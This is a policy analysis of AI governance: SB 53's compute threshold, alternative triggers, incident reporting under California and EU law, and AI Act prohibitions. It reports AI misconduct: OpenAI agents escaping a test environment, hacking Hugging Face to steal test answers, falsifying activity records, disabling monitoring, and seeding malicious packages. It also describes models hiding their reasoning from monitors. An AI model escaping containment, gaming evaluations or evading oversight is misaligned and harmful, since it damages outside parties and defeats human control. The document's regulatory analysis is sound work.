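On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's internal measurements of progress in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply to a proposal from OpenAI. One detail with more immediate consequences for existing law is that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took considerably less. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said the same on social media and added that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models. According to backslashN, McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

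Kaplan attributes this to algorithmic progress, which has accounted for most of the growth in capabilities. A developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run. Compute would still be perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need it for experiments and generating data. Those uses often aren't part of any one model's training total.

Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more than 10^26. The disclosure also covers only one company. Still, a law meant for the most capable models did not cover some of them little more than a year after Newsom signed it.

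SB 53 uses a compute threshold to define both the models and the developers it covers. A "frontier model" is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "frontier developer" is a company that has trained such a model or has started to. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

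Some duties depend on the model and others on the company. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, and its incident reports and summaries of internal use also concern frontier models. At the company level, every frontier developer must respect whistleblower protections, and large ones must also publish a safety framework and give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns.

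A company with $2 billion in revenue could train one model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP one year and release a better model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP the next. The company would still be a frontier developer, so its staff would keep their protections and its safety framework would stay on its website. But the framework only has to cover frontier models, and the new model isn't one, so the company could release it without a transparency report. If the company later withdrew the older model, its framework would no longer have to cover anything its customers use.

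A rival that has never used more than 6 × 10^25 operations to train a model has no obligations under SB 53, however capable its models are. Its revenue doesn't matter, because the $500 million test applies only to companies that already count as frontier developers. If Kaplan is right that a company can stay at the frontier with this amount of compute, such a rival is realistic.

Either company may publish the same reports voluntarily, and a large developer with a reputation to protect probably would. But the law would no longer require the reports, and the public might not notice the change. California has no register of covered developers, as Kwon and Casper pointed out, and outsiders were poor at estimating the compute totals. Two days before Kaplan's article, EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) still associated leading models with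 roughly 10^27 FLOP. This is a nearly pure case of quiet failure, and it came to light because a regulated company chose to disclose it.

机器之心 reports that Anthropic has asked lawmakers since June 2026 to lower the threshold for large developers to 10^25. That would bring models between the current threshold and the proposed one back under the rules. If lawmakers relied on this change alone, they would soon have to lower the threshold again. With sixfold yearly gains, developers need about 15 months to cut the compute for a given result by a factor of ten, and at the slower historical rate they need a little over two years.

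### The case for a rough first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept that compute is a poor measure of danger. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that a threshold should only pick out models for closer examination, and that regulators should base the actual safeguards on tests and risk assessments. Compute is practical for that purpose because it is a number that developers know early and auditors can check against records of chip use. Transformer adds that thresholds are the best available tool for reducing the burden of regulation, because they exempt nearly everyone. Without a threshold, regulators would have to examine models built by universities and hobbyists to confirm that they are harmless.

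In an early critique, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) concluded that the thresholds were shortsighted because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and because nobody can predict well which abilities will appear at which scale. Events since have supported the first reason. The objection is strong against any particular number, but weaker against a filter that officials set low and adjust often.

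Missing a dangerous model is a worse mistake for a filter than catching a harmless one. A second stage can release a harmless model after some paperwork, but there is usually no second stage for a dangerous model that the filter missed. A sensible filter would therefore be set too low on purpose, with an easy exit for harmless models and another way to cover dangerous ones it misses.

The AI Act has something like this design, since a provider can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. SB 53 has neither procedure. Unless the legislature changes the definition, California's officials cannot cover a model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, even if its test results are alarming. The first-filter defence is therefore much stronger for the European threshold than for the Californian one, although both use the same measure.

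### Company revenue and spending

One alternative to a compute threshold is to regulate companies above a certain size. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* combines the two. Its proposed duties would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but only if the developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

Financial thresholds have an advantage over training compute thresholds because, when a more efficient algorithm makes a model cheaper to train, a company competing at the frontier tends to spend the savings on more research rather than shrink its budget. Accountants also already audit revenue and spending. The spending test is the more important of Anthropic's two because it would cover a company that sells nothing and keeps its best models in-house.

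David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, has campaigned against the lower compute threshold. In October, he wrote that a bill drafted by Anthropic would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). In November, he argued that smaller developers would lose ground to larger rivals because they would find the costs harder to absorb, EconoTimes reports.

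This objection to the published proposal seems weak in the short run, because a start-up with $20 million in revenue and a $100 million research budget would be exempt even if it trained a model with 10^26 FLOP. The objection seems stronger in the long run, because the half-billion-dollar threshold is also a fixed number, and many companies that are nowhere near the frontier will earn that much if the AI industry keeps growing. Lawmakers could index the figure to the size of the industry, which is easier than indexing a compute threshold because the necessary data are public.

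Exempting the start-up is also the main weakness of company tests. A small team could distil a strong model, remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests and publish the weights. Regulators could learn almost nothing from the team's budget about the harm that might follow. Company tests work best for risks that come from being at the frontier, such as AI that automates AI research, and worst for abilities that no longer take much money to build.

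They also need a second test for the model, because otherwise a large company would have to prepare a risk report for each spam filter it trained. But if that test is the 10^25 condition, the company could escape the duties by training efficiently enough to stay below 10^25. A rule could instead cover a large company's most capable models, whatever their compute, and have the company show an auditor which ones those are. This would fix the gap in SB 53 for established developers, but not for the small team.

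### Capability tests as a trigger

Regulating models by what they can do would be more direct. If a law is meant to stop models from helping a novice make a biological weapon, a test of that ability should stay relevant however many new algorithms appear. It would cover the distilled student model and exempt the retailer's assistant.

A law that covers models based on their capabilities must specify which developers have to test for them. Requiring every developer to do so would burden the university laboratories that thresholds were meant to exempt. The requirement can't be limited to developers of dangerous models, because nobody knows which models are dangerous until they have been tested. Capability tests are therefore better suited to a second stage, after a simpler measure has selected which models to test. Compute or spending is the obvious candidate for that first measure.

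Tests also come late, because a developer can only test a model that exists, and by then its own staff may already be using it. Tests go out of date, and models can distinguish them from ordinary use. A tester who gives a model too little time or the wrong tools may also underestimate what it can do.

Kaplan nevertheless prefers a general capability score to pretraining loss as a basis for limits, partly because it is harder to manipulate. As 机器之心 summarises the argument, a company that wants a low score must either sell a worse product or lie, and auditors have a fair chance of catching the lie. This is plausible for an index of coding and mathematics, but much less so for weapons-related abilities, which few customers pay for. A developer could make its model appear bad at designing pathogens without losing sales, so commercial pressure gives the least protection on the tests that matter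 most to a safety law.

### Pretraining loss

OpenAI's proposal would measure the model's pretraining loss halfway through its development. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The tester takes the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token, then averages the results. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69, using natural logarithms. Perplexity is the same measurement on another scale, and a lower value of either means better prediction.

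In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed that developers agree on "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a replacement for monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

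Loss has an important advantage over compute because it stays the same if a better algorithm produces the same model with a sixth of the FLOP. It also doesn't saturate as benchmarks do, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

The proposal came when pretraining loss was falling quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. 机器之心 gives the loss of OpenAI's unreleased November model as 0.732. At the recent pace, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about eleven weeks, leaving very little time to agree on a limit at that level. The trend could be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but notes that the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord has raised the possibility and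 that OpenAI admits its test data are limited.

Kaplan raised three objections to using loss as a limit. The first was that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning. The capability scores in this table come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
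| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the much more capable o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also points to the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 and attributes much of it to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5.

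The second objection is that companies could make the loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. 机器之心 lists some of the methods, such as changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training or adding a second training objective. Neither has to harm the finished product, and customers don't buy a model for its loss. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a cruder example. A model that never writes the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any test text containing a Z. Auditors would catch that trick, but they would have more trouble with a company that had a legitimate research reason to stop training on next-token prediction.

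Even honest companies would report losses that can't be compared directly, because their models split text into tokens differently. Suppose one model reads a long word as a single token and gives it a probability of one quarter, for a loss of 1.39. Another splits the word in two and gives each half a probability of one half. It predicts the word equally well, but its loss per token is 0.69. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so comparing loss per token would put them much closer to any limit. Regulators could solve this problem by using a shared set of test texts and dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens.

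Kaplan's third objection is that a limit would increase risk. A company that could not improve its pre-training would apply more reinforcement learning to a smaller model. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to pursue its score over what its developers want. In an automated audit of four recent Claude models, Haiku 5.5, which had the weakest pre-training, had a misalignment score of 3.19, while Fable 5.2, which had the strongest, scored 2.67, the best of the four.

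Kaplan treats this evidence as preliminary because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to suspect that it was in a test. Four models from one company, trained for different purposes, couldn't settle the question anyway. On the other side, OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing down their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but expects the monitoring models to improve as well.

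Larsen and colleagues accept several of the criticisms but still support a loss limit, as a standard that the industry could correct over time. They are more concerned that companies would keep discovering better algorithms without using them, so progress could jump if the limit ended or one company broke it. They also find it plausible that reinforcement learning alone could turn an existing pre-trained model into a superhuman AI researcher.

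The two companies disagree less than the argument suggests. Pachocki wanted limits based on loss "and other measurements", and Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning alongside capability scores, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica likewise thinks that the share of development work done by AI and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as performance. Loss seems useful for deciding when to look more closely at a model that is still in training. But if loss had been the only trigger for a legal duty, the law would have missed reasoning models, the most important new type of model in recent years.

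### Limits on compute for capabilities research

The remaining proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), would regulate what a company does with all its chips. Each company would log every job it runs, including who started it and on which chips. It would convert the chip-hours to a common unit and classify each job by whether it helps make AI more capable. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them.

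In their example, a company without limits uses 66 percent of its compute to improve capabilities and 19 percent to serve customers. Under the proposal, the share for capabilities falls to 20 percent and the share for customers rises to 51 percent. In a companion post, also called *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself.

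Unlike the others, this measure counts experiments, data generation, reinforcement learning and the company's own use of AI agents for research, whether or not they contribute to a released model. Coverage would not depend on how many FLOP a particular Claude model took. Anthropic has already disclosed part of this information in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute.

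The definition of capabilities research is the weak part. Dean and Larsen admit that they cannot draw a crisp line and that many cases are unclear. Teaching a model to follow instructions reliably, for instance, makes it both safer and easier to sell. Their definition counts any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. This makes evasion harder but could displace useful safety research. They think strong auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. That error is large relative to the 15 percent cap but small relative to the reduction from 66 percent.

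A percentage cap also weakens over time. Under a 15 percent cap, a company that uses 60 of its 100 units of compute for capabilities research would have to cut that to 15. If its total later grew to 400 units, it could use 60 again, and better algorithms would let it achieve more with those 60 units than before. Regulators could cap the absolute amount instead, but they would then have another fixed number to keep up to date.

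Dean and Larsen suggest that companies start by putting the disclosures in their SB 53 safety frameworks, because misreporting there carries a penalty. Only large frontier developers have to publish these frameworks. A company that reached the frontier without training a model above 10^26 FLOP would have no legal duty to do so, so this alternative to compute thresholds would at first depend on California's compute threshold.

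## Safety duties and incident reporting under new kinds of AI use

A working trigger brings a company under a rule, but the rule's duties must also reduce the danger. They can stop doing so even if every covered company complies. California's SB 53 had been in force for less than seven months when an incident at OpenAI tested the law's duties.

### What SB 53 requires

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law requires large frontier developers to have a safety framework that explains how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only in-house. They may redact trade secrets and security details. Before releasing a new frontier model, developers must also produce a transparency report that covers the model's intended uses and restrictions, and large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments.

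Developers must also report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. They may not retaliate against staff who warn of catastrophic risks. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's yearly revenue.

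Regulators need incident reports because they cannot act on dangers they don't know about. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* makes this point about the similar duty in Europe. Whistleblowers can report incidents when a company does not. But late amendments to California's law narrowed who qualifies for protection, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The final text mainly protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who discovered a runaway agent while repairing a server might not qualify.

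### Following a company's own plan or passing a named test

SB 53 requires a large developer to write its own framework and comply with it, but does not set a test that a model must pass. A different law might, for example, require every model to refuse 99 percent of a fixed list of requests for malware.

The test named in the law is the same for every company, an inspector can check the result, and a company cannot make it easier. But its list of requests reflects how people misused models when the drafters wrote it. If the danger later comes from agents that work for days with little supervision, a model could refuse every request on the list and still be unsafe. A company could add a test for such agents to its own framework within weeks, while the legislature might need a year or more to add one to the law.

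A company can also use this freedom to weaken its framework. SB 53 requires it to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, but the new version does not have to be as strict as the old one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if they approached dangerous limits. A company that drops such a pledge from its framework can still comply with SB 53, because it only has to follow the current version.

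A named test goes out of date when the technology changes, while a company can also weaken its own framework because it finds the framework inconvenient. Such weakening is easier to trace, since anyone who kept the old version can compare it with the new one.

The duty to follow a framework is strongest when the framework makes specific promises. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued in September 2026 that OpenAI may have violated SB 53 by releasing new models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including some on loss of control. To prove such a violation, the state would only have to show that OpenAI had promised the documents and not published them, not that the models were dangerous. This gives companies a reason to promise less, because a commitment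 to "appropriate evaluation" is much harder to break than a commitment to publish a document by a certain date.

### How safety tests go out of date

A test is saturated when models get nearly everything right, so the scores no longer separate strong models from stronger ones. Saturation can make a law fail loudly or quietly, depending on how the law uses the score. If a law bans the release of any model that scores above 80 percent on a hacking test, and every new model scores 95, the law blocks all of them and developers complain at once. If the law only requires developers to publish their scores on the same test, it fails quietly, because the reports keep arriving on time but no longer show which model is the most dangerous.

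METR's experience gives an idea of the pace. In May 2026 it warned about results above 16 hours. By November it was using new, harder tasks, a change it could make without asking a legislature. The best public models then succeeded about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person roughly three working days.

Testers also need to see what a model is doing. Many developers have a second model read the first one's written reasoning and flag anything suspicious. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, writes that OpenAI reported in October that agents it used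 in-house had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring.

A developer might promise in its framework to monitor its models' reasoning, keep that promise, and truthfully report that the monitor found nothing. That report would have been more reassuring two years earlier, when models had to write down more of their reasoning.

Testing can itself be dangerous. The EU AI Act requires adversarial testing, and its Code of Practice expects companies to draw out a model's full abilities. Companies often weaken a model's safeguards to do this, since testers learn little about what a model could do if it refuses the task. This is sensible as long as the test environment can contain the model.

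### The July 2026 incident and California's definition

In July 2026, OpenAI models left an isolated test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and compromised some systems at Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

Hugging Face concluded that the intruders had been looking for the test answers and had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Stolen answers would have made the test score meaningless. The theft itself was probably better evidence of hacking ability than the test.

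OpenAI itself announced the incident on 21 July. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The table compares the statute's four categories of critical safety incident with what is publicly known about this one, using the Institute for Law & AI's reading of the law.

| Category | What makes it reportable | The July incident |
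|---|---|---|
| Theft of a model's weights | Death or bodily injury | No reported injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | At least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Far smaller known harm |
| Loss of control of a model | Death or bodily injury | Loss of control, but no reported injury |
| Deception that subverts the developer's controls | Materially increased catastrophic risk | Deception by some agents; the increase in risk is a matter of judgement |

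On this reading, the incident fell outside the loss-of-control category because nobody was hurt, even though OpenAI had plainly lost control of its models. The Future of Privacy Forum describes the category as covering injury or major property damage, but the incident seems not to meet that description either.

The deception category comes closest to covering the incident. Some of the agents falsified records of their own activity, and the category does not require injury. It excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit deception, but this evaluation was designed to measure hacking. The deception must also have shown a materially increased catastrophic risk, which the institute argues a developer cannot judge with confidence. The state's conclusion implies that the incident did not meet this condition either, although a reasonable official could have decided otherwise, given that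 hundreds of agents had attacked another company.

The drafters used injury to separate serious incidents from trivial ones. That works fairly well for machines that can harm people only by physically injuring them. But an AI agent can escape its developer's control and break into another company without doing much lasting damage, and the next such incident might do much more. Aviation regulators collect near-miss reports for this reason.

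A qualifying report would have given the state little information. The developer only has to give the date, explain why the event counts as a critical safety incident, say whether it arose from in-house use, and add a "short and plain" account of what happened. The institute found nothing in the law that lets the Office of Emergency Services demand a technical investigation or a follow-up report. The office also cannot pass a report to other developers that may have the same weakness. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's announcement, so sharing a report could have been useful.

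The quarterly summaries of internal use do not fill the gap, because a large developer has to send only the assessments it chose to carry out. It can therefore limit what the state learns by carrying out fewer.

### OpenAI's amendment and the vetoed bill

A month after its announcement, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI as the first major AI company to ask for changes to the law. OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for behaviour that might bypass another organisation's security controls and expose its confidential information.

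OpenAI's wording would probably have covered the Hugging Face incident, but it is closely tailored to that incident. In May 2026, OpenAI agents had flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. The wording might cover the attempted thefts but not the flooding, because anyone can upload a package to a public registry without bypassing its security. It would not cover an agent that escaped and copied its own weights to a rented server without compromising anyone else's information.

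The Institute for Law & AI proposes a longer list of events that developers would have to report whether or not any harm followed. The list includes unauthorised access to unreleased weights, a model's circumvention of its developer's controls, and any autonomous cyberattack. Developers would also need reasonable procedures for detecting such events, so that they could not avoid reporting by failing to look. The duty would cover all of a frontier developer's foundation models, because the model mainly responsible for the July breach may have been below SB 53's compute threshold, though public data are not enough to confirm this.

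This list matches the risk better, but it may be too broad. Models in training often find small ways around a control, such as editing a test instead of fixing the program it checks. If every such case were reportable, the office could receive thousands of reports and overlook an important one. The institute is still right to prefer observable events, but the state would probably need a separate, faster channel for reporting events that affect outsiders.

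State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said that Governor Newsom should have accepted the original version, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. Under that bill, developers would have needed safety protocols and the ability to fully shut down a model before they began training it. They would also have had to undergo yearly outside audits and report incidents within 72 hours. Penalties could have reached 10 percent of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones.

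Wiener has a good case on the definition. SB 1047 counted as an incident any autonomous behaviour that no user had requested, even without an injury, if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. OpenAI could have disputed that the risk had increased, but its case would have been weaker than under SB 53. SB 1047's duties also began before training, so they would already have applied when the incident happened, during an evaluation.

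The shutdown requirement is less convincing as a remedy. Monitoring would have mattered more than a shutdown switch, because a company has to notice an escape before it can stop it. The intrusion lasted about two and a half days, and the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) refers to agents that hacked other companies, in some instances undetected for months.

In that order, Newsom asked state agencies to propose a wider definition of critical safety incidents that would cover the recent cases. The order also revived parts of the vetoed bill, as Kuang (2026) noted in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the resulting recommendations, under which the state would also set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent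 testing during training, development and deployment. Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

SB 53 lets companies loosen their own requirements. State standards would prevent this, but California would have to keep them current. If the legislature wrote specific tests into the statute, they would have the same weakness as the malware list, because they would become outdated unless the legislature amended them.

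### Why OpenAI's report to the EU proves less than it seems

OpenAI reported the incident to the European AI Office. The Institute for Law & AI attributes this apparent success for the EU AI Act partly to luck.

Article 55 requires reporting of "serious incidents", but the Act defines that term only for AI systems because legislators did not adapt the definition when they added the chapter on general-purpose models. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

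The European definition, read literally, leaves out the July incident for much the same reason as the Californian one. Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, no public evidence suggests a sufficiently serious breach of fundamental rights, and "property" appears to mean physical objects.

The Commission had already extended the definition in its guidelines to include serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model or its physical infrastructure. One of its examples is a model that copies its own weights out of a secure environment, which implies that the model can be the attacker as well as the target. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, has similar wording. Neither text binds a court, but the Commission enforces the Act and says it will follow its own reading. The Commission could close the gap without new legislation, which no official in California had the power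 to do.

OpenAI's other decisions show how much still depends on the company. It did not report the RubyGems incident to the AI Office, and it has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute suspects that unclear rules are at least part of the reason.

### Whether EU law covers models that stay in-house

An internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release had the broadest confirmed role in the July incident. The AI Act generally applies to models that a company has placed on the EU market, and it excludes research, testing and development before that point. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers argue this exclusion puts such tests outside the Act.

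Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that companies cannot assume a model is outside the Act just because it stays in-house. One of the Act's recitals supports this view. It exempts a company's own model if used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product and do not affect people's rights, but states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

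The research exclusion is also limited, because it does not cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI could reply that it had planned a sealed test and never meant to run one on anyone's live servers. The exclusion's wording gives this reply some support, but accepting it would reward a company for containing its models badly.

Some authors also argue that a model intended for the EU market must comply from the start of its development, even though enforcement begins only at launch. This would cover most models that companies test before release, but not a model that a company plans to keep for its own researchers.

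The Institute for Law & AI found a narrower way the reporting duty could apply to the July incident. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released that model on 9 July, after the incident began but before the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems. The Act covers incidents to which a model leads "directly or indirectly", so Sol's involvement could trigger the duty. A useful report would then have to describe the internal model too, because it caused most of the damage.

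This reasoning is persuasive, but it depends on a released model having taken part. If the internal model had acted alone, only the broader, less certain arguments would remain. Andrš points out that the question matters especially for AI systems that build their own successors, since companies often use such systems only in-house.

The institute would extend reporting to internal models whenever an effect in the EU is foreseeable, although it is unsure whether the current text allows this. It also suggests protecting companies from sanctions if they report, as aviation does. This would encourage companies that fear a fine to report, but it could also let a careless company escape punishment by confessing promptly. The AI Office would avoid most of that problem if it instead treated full reporting only as a sign of good faith.

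The Commission may soon have to take a position on whether the Act covers internal tests. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Neither requesting information nor opening an investigation establishes that the Act covers internal tests. If the Commission fined a company over such a test, the company could challenge the fine in the EU's courts and force a decision on the question.

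### Whether the law produces evidence for the next one

The best defence of SB 53 is that it was meant as an interim rule. Singer, Bateman and colleagues write in the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* that legislating too early may entrench bad policies, but waiting may leave people exposed. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose evidence about those practices, and gives government a role in checking it. The evidence should then help lawmakers write a better law.

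The July incident supports part of this defence. SB 53 gave people a specific text to compare with the incident, and within a month OpenAI itself had proposed an amendment. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking a promise because the promise was public. A law with a detailed but mistaken list of tests might have left less room for correction.

OpenAI disclosed the incident voluntarily rather than under SB 53's reporting duty, and California's investigators learned more by using powers that do not come from that law. The Attorney General's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September and sued the company on 16 November. Xinhua reports that, according to the state's complaint, OpenAI told investigators its agents had escaped its control during tests more than 80 times, although it had made only 27 of these cases public.

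In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the safeguards needed to protect the public. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July. No court has ruled on the dispute yet.

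The lawsuit partly supports Dickinson's case for general law, since it relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, which were written without AI in mind. But general law is also hard to apply to the case. The Institute for Law & AI considers a claim under the federal anti-hacking statute arguable, though courts would have to decide whether a company can have the required intent when its agents act on their own. Even a successful suit comes after the damage, and prosecutors have to know about an incident before they can sue over it.

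Singer and colleagues accept that California needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. This is a large concession for a law whose main purpose is to produce evidence. If the complaint's figures are right, more than 50 losses of control stayed out of public view until investigators asked, and a legislature that relied on SB 53's reports would have drafted its next law without knowing about them.

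## Prohibitions and what new technology does to them

A prohibition spares officials much of the work that California and the EU found difficult, such as choosing a safety test or deciding which near-misses a company must report. Whether a ban lasts depends mostly on its definition, which can take three forms. A ban by list names particular practices or products. A ban by number covers anything above a measured limit, such as the speed of a chip. A ban by purpose covers whatever people make or keep for a stated purpose, such as poisoning other people.

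### The practices listed in Article 5

The EU AI Act bans the specific practices it lists. Its original Article 5, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, listed eight, and these bans have applied since February 2025.

| Forbidden practice | What narrows the ban |
|---|---|
| Manipulating people by subliminal or deceptive techniques | It must distort a decision and be reasonably likely to cause significant harm |
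| Exploiting age, disability or a social or economic situation | The same test of distortion and harm |
| Scoring people on their behaviour or personality | The score must lead to unjustified treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting |
| Predicting that someone will commit a crime | Only predictions based solely on profiling or personality |
| Scraping faces to build recognition databases | Only untargeted scraping |
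| Inferring emotions | Only at work and in education, with medical and safety exceptions |
| Inferring race, religion, politics or sexuality from biometric data | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired data is exempt |
| Identifying people in public in real time for the police | Exceptions for missing people, imminent threats and suspects in serious crimes |

The Commission's 2021 proposal covered only manipulation, exploitation of vulnerable groups, social scoring and real-time identification. Legislators added the other four during the negotiations, according to *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025).

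Most of the narrowing conditions protect lawful uses, but they also leave room for new products. An employer may not use a camera to judge its workers' moods, but a shop may use the same camera on its customers, and a companion chatbot may continuously infer its user's emotions. The ban on real-time identification does not cover police searches for a face in recorded footage, however fast those searches become, although other rules in the Act do.

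The ban on manipulation should last longer because it describes an effect, so it would cover a persuasive chatbot as readily as an older advertising system. That also makes it harder to enforce, because a regulator must show that the system distorted someone's decision. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says in *Prohibited practices* that Article 5 requires a case-by-case assessment.

### Seven years from DeepNude to a ban

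None of the eight entries covered "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of a real person into a fake nude. In March 2026 the Commission told members of the European Parliament that it had checked and concluded that the Act did not ban systems that make such images or child sexual abuse material, according to The Irish Times' *Apps creating child abuse content not banned under existing EU law* (2026). The entries in the table cover uses such as distorting people's decisions, scoring people and identifying faces in a crowd, and nudification apps do none of these. The Act's transparency rules for deepfakes would at most have required a label on the picture.

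The practice predated the Act. In June 2019 the creators of DeepNude, an app that undressed pictures of women, withdrew it a few months after its launch, saying they had never expected it to go viral (*'DeepNude' app to 'undress' women shut down after furor*, 2019). A successor soon appeared on Telegram as a free bot that anyone could use from a phone (Sensity, *Automating Image Abuse*, 2020). Tech Brew's *Uncovering a malicious deepfake ecosystem on Telegram* (2020) put the output at more than 104,000 fake nudes of real women. By September 2023 the practice had become a business, with over 24 million unique visitors to 34 providers (Lakatos, *A Revealing Picture*, 2023).

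| Starting point | Date | Time until the ban applied on 2 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepNude's creators withdraw it | June 2019 | 7 years 5 months |
| Sensity reports on the Telegram bot | October 2020 | 6 years 1 month |
| Lakatos's count of visitors | September 2023 | Just over 3 years |
| 57 members of Parliament call for a ban | January 2026 | Under 11 months |

It is probably fairest to measure the lag from 2023, because a ban written earlier, for one withdrawn app, would have looked premature. The lag was still three years, and legislative procedure took up very little of it. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 13 March 2026, Parliament confirmed its own on 25 March, and the Council gave final approval on 29 June.

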